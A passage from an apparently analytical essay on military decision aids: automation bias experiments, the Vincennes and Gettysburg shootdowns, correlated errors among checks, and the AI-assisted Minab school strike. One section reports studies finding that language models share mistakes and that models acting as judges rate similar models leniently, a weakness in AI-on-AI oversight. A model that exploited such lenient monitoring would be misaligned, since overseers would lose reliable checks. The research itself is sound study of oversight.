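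The aid correctly identifies 95 percent of ordinary aircraft but only 20 percent of unusual ones. For simplicity, we assume that the operators are equally accurate on both kinds and that their errors are unrelated to the aid's.

| | Errors per 1,000 ordinary aircraft | Errors per 1,000 unusual aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Operator without the aid | 230 | 230 |
| Operator similar to the cadets | 125 | 269 |
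| Operator twice as hard to persuade | 177 | 249 |
| Operator who accepts all advice | 50 | 800 |

On ordinary aircraft, the operator similar to the cadets makes many more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. The aid had offered to correct about 109 of the operator's 125 errors, and only four came from giving up a right answer. On unusual aircraft, the same operator gives up about 62 right answers and gains only 23 corrections, so the aid makes the operator less accurate.

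Greater scepticism adds 52 errors per thousand ordinary aircraft and removes about 20 per thousand unusual ones. A commander who cared only about the total would want operators to trust the aid more, while one who feared the unusual cases might want them to trust it less. Telling operators to be more or less trusting in general reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, operators have to recognise when the aid is weak, and neither aircraft experiment tested whether they can.

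Rejecting an aid's correct advice can also have the same result as accepting its errors. An operator who has already judged a friendly aircraft hostile may reject the aid's correct "friendly" label and commit fratricide. The crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing.

### Soldiers' trust in targeting and command aids

Officers say that accuracy and human control would make them trust AI. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that US service members questioned the merits of teaming with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-peer adversary. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) gives a fuller account. In October 2023, Lushenko showed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges descriptions of AI systems that differed in nine respects, including precision, autonomy, purpose and expected casualties.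 The officers rated their trust in each system, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Officers' average trust was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with the lowest, which was still described as moderate precision. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when a human kept some control and international rules applied. Their trust rose with the system's stated quality, which is the opposite of a blanket aversion to algorithms.

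But a trust rating doesn't show what an officer would do with a particular recommendation. The survey was meant to study strategic decisions, but its questions were about a new army technology in a large war. Some officers may have pictured this technology as a weapon rather than an adviser to a headquarters. An officer who trusts a system because of its stated precision could also trust it too much in unusual cases, where the stated figure may not apply.

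*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments that came closer to the actual work of choosing targets. In them, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. Shereshevsky (2026), who did this work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

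Those results are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence about errors. Soldiers can prefer a human source to an AI and still trust both too much. Whether refusing a strike is a mistake depends on whether the target is genuine. If the AI has misidentified a family home as a target, refusing prevents a catastrophic error. Extra detail is also useful only if it makes people more willing to approve sound recommendations than unsound ones.

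People may behave differently in an experiment than in a war. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the paper's mention of reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify targets in Gaza. Many operators reportedly trusted the system so much that they approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The experiment and the reports could both be accurate, because operators who process thousands of recommendations have less time for each one, and more chance to get used to accepting them, than someone who judges a few in a study.

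Soldiers can also ignore an aid without distrusting it in particular. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to play the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person approached friendly soldiers, and was allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those from an object-recognition AI, and some of these labels were wrong.

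Neither kind of label significantly affected the cadets' decisions, but the object the person was holding had a large effect. In the sharper version of one set of clips, the fitted model implies that cadets decided correctly about nine times in ten when the person carried a rifle, but only about three times in ten when the person carried a camera. They were therefore shooting at many people who posed no threat, and correct labels did not measurably help. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

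Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets may simply have trusted their own eyes. They also note that they had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. Militaries give similar warnings to prevent over-reliance, but warning operators without telling them when the aid is likely to fail could make them discard its correct advice as well.

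## Stress and expectation: USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

People in the aircraft identification experiments had only seconds to answer, but they were not under attack. Stress could make operators rely on an aid more or less. A hurried operator may accept a label because checking takes too long, or may be too busy to read the aid's output at all. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 study of automation bias, say that time limits, workload and stress can make the bias worse or reduce it.

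### Haste and reliance

In two experiments by Rieger and Manzey (2020), participants screened X-ray images of luggage on their own, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. They had either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. According to Salatino and colleagues, time pressure affected performance whether or not people had an aid, and participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. These results don't establish that participants deferred to the aid more when they were hurried, which is the usual worry.

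*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* describes a task closer to military work. Participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, with either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With less time they used the advice less accurately, accepting more wrong recommendations, rejecting more right ones, or both. A more transparent aid improved accuracy but did not eliminate the harm from time pressure.

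How accurately people use an aid matters more than how much they rely on it, because relying on it in a hurry can be sensible. Suppose an operator is right 90 percent of the time when unhurried and 70 percent when hurried, while the aid is right 85 percent of the time in both conditions (invented figures). When the two disagree, the unhurried operator should usually keep their own answer, and the hurried operator should usually take the aid's. But if the aid is right on only 40 percent of some unusual kind of case, a hurried operator who always defers will get 60 percent of those cases wrong, instead of the 30 percent they would get wrong without the aid.

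Experiments on workload also conflict. When people in a flight simulator also had to steer, they missed most failures of an aid whose reliability stayed constant, but interruptions and harder tasks made no difference to clinicians prescribing drugs with faulty software. None of these experiments put anyone in danger. The evidence on danger, noise and fatigue comes mainly from investigations of shootdowns, which are detailed but have no control group.

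### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded the aircraft's movements second by second and many of the operators' button presses. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could therefore compare the recordings with what the crew remembered. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) sets out the results.

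The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. One of the ship's two guns had jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, and books and equipment fell off desks in the combat information centre, the room from which the ship's commander, Captain Rogers, directed the battle. Just over seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about the last four.

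The ship's own account, sent later that day, differed from the Aegis recordings on every important point.

| | Aegis recordings | The ship's account |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude around launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Type of aircraft | None determined | F-14 fighter |

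The IFF error probably began with a separate display that one operator used to query aircraft. The operator had to set the distance from which the device accepted replies, and this setting did not follow an aircraft as it moved. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the device still accepted replies from near the airport. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply, and that atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship. American intelligence had linked the reply's code, 1100, to Iranian F-14s, so the operator announced a possible F-14. Another crew member then added that label to the track on the large screen.

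The altitude error is stranger, because the crew had been reading the altitude correctly. In successive radio warnings to turn away, they gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, even when they addressed it as an Iranian fighter. But when the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, who relayed data to the ship's decision-makers, began to report that it was descending. Twenty to thirty seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire.

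Rogers did not check the aircraft's altitude himself. The large screens could not display it, and he was concentrating on the gunboats. He relied on an experienced air-warfare officer, whose console showed that the aircraft was climbing. The officer passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the altitude readout, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

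Rogers had also moved this officer out of the ship's usual air-warfare post and put a less experienced one there. The change weakened a check on the information reaching the captain. In the last minute, the replacement repeatedly pressed the "engage" button without first selecting a weapon, while the system kept prompting for one.

Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter, so stress did not simply make the crew quick to shoot. The delay gave the crew more time to notice that the aircraft was climbing, but left them less time to resolve doubts once it came closer.

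### Scenario fulfilment

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist advised Fogarty on why the crew's memories differed so much from the recordings. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people become convinced that a particular event is happening and unconsciously make new information fit it. On this account, the coordinator was so sure that an F-14 was attacking that the climbing aircraft seemed to be descending.

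The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas eight days earlier, and commanders had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. Iranian jets had flown during a sea battle in April. The crew also knew that an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked USS Stark, another American warship, the year before.

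Using such knowledge is sound when the data are ambiguous, since an unidentified aircraft is more likely to be hostile when attacks are common. In scenario fulfilment, however, the expectation changes how people read the data, and they then treat the changed reading as new support for the expectation. If this happened aboard the Vincennes, Rogers took the reported descent as a second reason to believe the aircraft was an F-14, although that belief had produced the report.

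Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have called out only the aircraft's distance, or mixed up distance and altitude. A listener who mistook miles for thousands of feet would have heard the aircraft lose 1,000 feet for every mile it flew, which is exactly the rate of descent in the coordinator's reports. The 7,800 feet that several people remembered may have come from the falling wreckage, which Aegis recorded at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit.

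A simple mix-up and scenario fulfilment could both have occurred, because people who expect a dive are less likely to question a report of one. However, the psychological diagnosis came after the event, and Fogarty worded it cautiously. Scenario fulfilment plausibly explains how expectation can distort a reading, but it has not been proven to have caused the shootdown.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. An aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and this one was flying towards the ship from a military airfield without answering warnings. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

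The crew's version also shaped the first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe initially said the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty later found it had been climbing inside the corridor.

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and two of them recalled thinking it was a Haj flight, carrying Muslim pilgrims. The ship's captain considered it no threat. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, so its crew's calmer judgement fits the idea that stress contributed to the error. But the aircraft was also not heading for the Sides, which made it easier to dismiss. Even on the Vincennes, one officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

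### Did Aegis identify the aircraft as civilian?

Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this still required human judgement. The official record therefore contradicts the common account that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overruled it.

Aegis recorded a Mode III reply, which was consistent with an airliner but did not rule out a fighter. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes Mode III as civilian, but any aircraft can use it, and Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit both Mode II and Mode III. The steady climb also pointed to an airliner, but not conclusively.

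An operator entered the new track as "unknown assumed enemy", following standing orders for aircraft coming from Iran, so the crew's screens showed a hostile label from the start. The Gulf area had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week, so the rule was likely to mislabel many harmless aircraft. Crist ordered it corrected after the shootdown. The crew tried to check the airline timetable but, according to Naval History and Heritage Command, found no matching flight. The room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

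Kahn and colleagues see the case as bias against automation, and the air-warfare officer's testimony about trusting people more than data gives them some support. But this was probably not algorithm aversion, because there is little sign that anyone compared the altitude display, which was correct, with the spoken reports and chose to disbelieve the display. In the last half minute, the people who mattered most did not read it. The crew also placed too much trust in a misleading readout on the separate IFF display.

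Aegis may have contributed to the error indirectly. The commander of the regional task force approved the engagement from another ship without a usable live data link. The U.S. Department of Defense report lists confidence in Aegis among the reasons for the approval, although the F-14 identification had come from the crew. An aid's good reputation can make people trust a claim more, even when the claim did not come from the aid. The report also warns that naval weapons can reach targets too far away for sensors to identify, and often react faster than sensors can identify a target.

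Aegis tracked the airliner's altitude and speed more accurately than the crew reported them, so the case fits the first premise of the argument about decision aids unusually well. It fits the second premise less well, because the crew's worst mistake did not come from following a wrong Aegis reading. The case is evidence of a different route to catastrophe, in which an accurate aid fails to prevent an error because nobody looks at it.

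### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, was expecting an attack when it launched two missiles at friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two people aboard the first jet ejected before the missile struck it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation, released a year after the incident.

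The Gettysburg's crew thought the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the rebel group that controls much of Yemen. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy units more than 200 times since October 2023. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the carrier's strike group had just spent several hours defending itself against missiles and drones. Refusing to fire at any unidentified contact would also have carried a serious risk.

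Several sources of information had failed or worked only intermittently. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF sometimes displayed stale information and sometimes did not show Mode 5 replies. Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also deteriorated, and Air Force Times reports that it went down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before it fired, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

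The people on watch did not know that their IFF was faulty. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning, and its operators saw them as unknown contacts.

A missing friendly reply is strong evidence of danger only if the equipment works. Suppose, using invented figures, that operators expect one missile for every ten friendly aircraft, and that a working IFF marks 98 percent of the friendly aircraft correctly. An unmarked contact then has an 83 percent chance of being a missile. If a fault leaves half of the friendly aircraft unmarked, the chance falls to 17 percent. The contact would look the same on the screen either way, so an operator who did not know about the fault would be far too confident that it was a missile.

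Other people in the strike group could have supplied some of the missing information. The Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defence, but TWZ reports that it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Its crew took no part in planning that day's attack on Houthi targets. They believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and some radio messages had gone unacknowledged. A strike group official complained to investigators that a joint exercise had lasted only two days, leaving no time to try another approach when something did not work.

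The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their criticism that these people failed to provide "forceful backup", which in the Navy means speaking up firmly to correct a colleague. At about the time of the launches, the strike group's lawyer noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly forces, where others had reported a missile. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The investigators also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

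Over-trust was part of the problem, since the investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. But the operators believed this because nobody had told them about the IFF fault. If they had been more sceptical of machines in general, they might have checked more, but they still would not have known which machine had failed.

Ignorance of the fault best explains why the jets appeared as unknown contacts, but not why the crew took them for missiles, which was probably due more to the hours of real attacks. Poor teamwork best explains why the mistake went uncorrected long enough for two launches. Automation bias in the strict sense may also have contributed, because The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets to be friendly. Establishing this would require knowing whether the operators relied on the missing IFF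 replies instead of checking those data, or were too busy to put the data together. The investigators thought that physiological and psychological factors may also have reduced the crew's understanding, but this is too general to distinguish the effects of fatigue from those of expectation.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasizes teamwork more than equipment. Its short summary of the causes lists the lack of joint training, backup and cohesion, and leaves out the IFF fault. This is a reasonable account of what people could have prevented that night, but it doesn't explain the whole failure, because the fault was not confined to one ship. A naval officer told TWZ that the IFF problem existed "across the board", and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies.

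The two naval inquiries also judged the captains by different standards. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had received and used, and concluded that he had. The Gettysburg investigators compared the captain's decision with all the information available, and concluded that the decision was wrong. Rogers would have fared worse by that stricter standard, because consoles in the same room showed the correct altitude.

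### Shootdowns by aircrew

Pilots also reportedly shot down friendly aircraft in 2026. Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March, local time, during the war with Iran. All six people aboard ejected safely. US Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said that the cause was under investigation (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

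The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three people familiar with initial reports, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ (2026) relayed the story and could not confirm it, but found it plausible because all the crews survived and the visible damage to one jet was lighter than a large ground-launched missile would usually cause. Those details help identify the weapon that hit the jets but don't explain why anyone fired it.

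On 4 December a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) also reports that Central Command attributed the loss to friendly fire. The phrase "incorrect targeting" does not explain why the mistake happened.

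None of these accounts covers what the attacking pilots saw on their displays, whether IFF was working, or whether a computer had labelled the targets, so the losses are not evidence for or against decision aids. They also don't show how often people err without aids, because fighter pilots normally have their own radar and electronic identification.

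## Correlated errors: when several checks fail at once

IFF, Link 16 and colleagues on the radio could each have shown the crew of the Gettysburg that the approaching jets were friendly, but none did in time. Militaries use several checks because they expect one to catch what another misses. That works well only if the checks tend to fail in different cases.

Two checkers make independent errors if a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses. If a miss by one makes a miss by the other more likely, their errors are correlated.

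### What a second check adds

Suppose that two checkers each miss a share *p* of the mistakes they see. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same mistakes. The chance that both miss a given mistake is

*p² + r·p(1 − p)*

If the two misses were independent, both would happen with probability *p²*. A yes-or-no event with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so two misses with correlation *r* have covariance *r·p*(1 − *p*), which is the extra chance that they coincide.

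| Each checker misses | Correlation | Both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 2% | 0 | 0.04% | 98% |
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.24% | 88% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 1.02% | 49% |

Two checkers who each miss 2 percent of mistakes, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, let through about four times as many mistakes as two independent checkers who each miss 5 percent. A correlation of about 0.11 is enough to cancel the gain from the lower miss rate. A military could create such a correlation by giving the same excellent aid to the people who propose targets and the people who review them.

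Correlation has a different effect on units that judge different targets. Suppose a hundred batteries each have a 1 percent chance of firing on a friendly aircraft during a crisis. On average, one will do so, whether or not their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, there is a 37 percent chance that no battery fires wrongly and almost no chance that ten do. If one shared flaw causes all the errors, there is a 99 percent chance that none fires wrongly and a 1 percent chance that all hundred do. Shared software therefore makes errors more frequent when several checks on the same decision rely on it. When separate decisions rely on it, the average number of errors stays the same, but they tend to happen together. This could still matter a great deal, since an ally or a rival might mistake a hundred wrongful shots in one day for a deliberate attack.

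### Where the correlation comes from

Checks that rely on the same sensor can fail together. Two operators who read the same false radar return will probably both be wrong, so early-warning commands look for agreement between satellites and ground radars.

Checks can also use different equipment but share data. Maven proposes targets by cross-referencing many sources, including the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to Defense One (2026). An analyst who checks a Maven proposal against the same database will find that the two agree, even if the database is wrong.

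Shared software or models are a third source. A second cruiser would have been a poor check on the Gettysburg's IFF, because the fault affected the whole fleet. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) illustrates how widely one system can spread. Bad conditions can also affect every copy of a model at once. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects overall but less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts averaged 84 percent, so on those figures Maven did not meet the first premise, that the aid errs less often than people. The figures are now at least two years old.

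Finally, reviewers can influence one another or follow the same recommendation. The British radiologists detected far fewer of the cancers their AI had left unmarked, so two radiologists who saw the same marks would tend to miss the same cancers. In Skitka's flight task, adding a second student to watch the instruments did not reduce errors.

Errors can be correlated even without any of these links, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 2 percent of mistakes are hard to catch, and each of two checkers misses half of those and 1 percent of the ordinary ones. Suppose also that the checkers err independently on any given mistake. Each then misses about 2 percent of all mistakes, but they both miss the same mistake about 0.5 percent of the time, which is 13 times the rate expected if their errors were independent overall. The correlation is about 0.24, and it comes entirely from the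 hard, unusual cases that matter most in a crisis.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. The benefit would be large if the versions failed independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked separately, using the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment.

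Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. On two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs.

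Voting among three versions would still have reduced failures by a factor of about 19. The published counts imply that the average version failed about 700 times in a million, while two or more of three randomly chosen versions failed together about 37 times. If failures had been independent, that number would have been about one. One student project isn't enough to estimate the correlation for military software in general, but it shows that writing versions separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

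### Language models with the same mistakes

A headquarters might use one company's language model to check another's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

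The 60 percent figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. It can't be used as *r*, because the formula depends on how often both are wrong. When the only possible answers are "hostile" and "friendly", two models always agree when both are wrong, even if they are rarely both wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for how often accurate models agree because both are right. They also found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A model might therefore be lenient when reviewing a similar model's output.

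The models in Wind and colleagues' radiology study also tended to fail together on the worst questions. Picking out the worst questions exaggerates the overlap, but a second opinion would be most useful on those questions. None of these studies tested models on military intelligence, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

### Many users of one algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically how a more accurate algorithm can make a group's decisions worse. In the paper's model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either staff. One employer picks first, and the other picks from whoever is left.

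Under some conditions, two employers each do better by using the same algorithm, whatever the other does, yet their hires are worse on average than if both had relied on their staff. If both use the algorithm and it wrongly ranks a weak candidate second, the employer who chooses second will hire that candidate. A separate staff ranking would bring new information to the second choice. This result holds only if the algorithm's advantage over the staff is fairly small, since two employers would do well to share a perfect ranking.

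Military units don't usually compete for targets as employers compete for staff, and the model concerns average quality, not rare disasters. It is more relevant to procurement, where each headquarters may sensibly choose the most accurate system for itself without anyone counting the loss of an independent opinion elsewhere.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during morning lessons. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead, according to Egypt Independent. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command, Admiral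 Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and blamed outdated target data. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that the building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016 it was separated from the base and given its own fence, entrances and playgrounds. The DIA still listed it as part of the base, and Central Command officers reportedly drew up the target coordinates from that listing without checking it against current images.

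US doctrine also calls for military lawyers to confirm that targets are lawful. But Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same listing would not have found the error. The lawyers and the targeting officers could have made the same mistake even if they were all careful and had quite different training.

Reviewers who rely on the same listing can all miss the same errors. Suppose a hypothetical target list contains ten outdated entries, and three reviewers examine each one. If each reviewer independently checks current images and catches 80 percent of the outdated entries, an average of 0.08 outdated entries will get past all three. If the reviewers consult only the listing, all ten will get past them.

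The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that at least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, using a tool with no link to the official target database. Commanders never received the note, and nobody updated the database despite repeated reviews of the building. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Keeping systems separate can contain errors, but here it kept a correction from reaching the target database.

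The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the building had already been separate from the base for several years. Newer images would have helped, but even these should have shown the separation to anyone who compared them with earlier ones.

### People or Maven?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who attributed the error to the people who had built the target lists. The base was probably a "deliberate target", which analysts select in advance, while the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The sources also thought software might have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or finding the school online. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian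 business listings.

Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. According to Albergotti, if they had noticed an anomaly, they would have sent it for analysis by computer-vision software, which can detect small changes between images. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether they did. But if the software ran only on cases that a reviewer already found suspicious, it could not catch anything the reviewer missed. The order of the checks would then have correlated their errors, even if people and software have very different weaknesses.

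Earlier mistakes also support the view that such an error did not require AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

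Later reporting described a larger role for Maven. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg investigation whose sources included people involved in the military's internal review. The sources said that the school site was among the targets Maven recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site.

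The missing specialists might have helped more than another person checking the database. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) notes that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using multiple intelligence sources and teams that advised on the civilian surroundings. Such a team might have examined the site's surroundings instead of relying on its database entry. But Bloomberg linked the team's absence to staff cuts and decisions about its role, so the absence isn't evidence that Maven made commanders drop a check.

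Both accounts trace the error to military records that wrongly described the building, and in neither did Maven invent the target. They differ on whether people would have caught the error without Maven. Just Security suggests that software "may have laundered it into the strike package" by making an old listing look like fresh analysis. The reports of misplaced confidence support this, but earlier reviews had left the listing unchanged, so people might have missed the error anyway.

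Critics also blame speed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that operators have very little time to review targets, and that design flaws can cause outsized problems when software combines so much of the intelligence. US and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets within a month. But the military could have checked a fixed site like the one in Minab at any time in the preceding years, so haste on the day is at most part of the explanation. The pace more clearly removed the chance to learn from one mistake before striking the next target.

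Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. Lewis thinks it matters more that somebody checks the result afterwards than whether a person or a machine decides. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses before Congress also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

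The final investigation could settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not released it by 26 November, more than three weeks after the midterm elections. Egypt Independent reports that Central Command received the findings in April, and that an official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the vote.

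### Correcting every copy at once

A shared system also has an advantage, because one correction can reach every user. Training 100,000 people out of a bad habit would take far longer than updating their software. With so many users, someone is also likely to encounter a rare fault sooner, but this helps only if they report it and others listen.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from September that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes Maven, had already made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

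The added public information should reduce the correlation most. Information about the school had been online for years, so a search could have contradicted the DIA's listing. Rechecking a target against the same database and images would be much less useful. No published test shows how many outdated targets the new version catches, or how often it wrongly flags a genuine target.

Whether a shared correction makes up for a shared flaw depends largely on timing. Suppose a hundred headquarters use different systems, each with its own flaw that nobody notices until it causes a mistaken strike. They could make a hundred mistaken strikes before correcting all the flaws. If they instead share one system with one flaw, the first mistaken strike could lead to a correction that prevents the other ninety-nine. But if the conditions that trigger the flaw arise at all hundred headquarters on the same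 day, they may all make the mistake before anyone can correct the flaw.

The opening day of the Iran war was closer to the second situation. According to DeCamp, Bloomberg found that Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike. Even a correction the next morning would have come after more than a thousand targets had been hit. A hurried correction can also spread a new fault. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

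Even with the update, Maven cannot independently correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World. Unless somebody changes the entry, an officer who consults the database without Maven's new warnings could still find the old label.

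## False warnings of attack and the rarity of real ones

A military can correct a targeting system after a mistaken strike, but it may get no chance to correct a nuclear warning system after a mistaken launch. A nuclear warning system is designed to detect an event that has never happened, so nearly all its warnings will be false even if it is extremely accurate.

### What an alarm is worth

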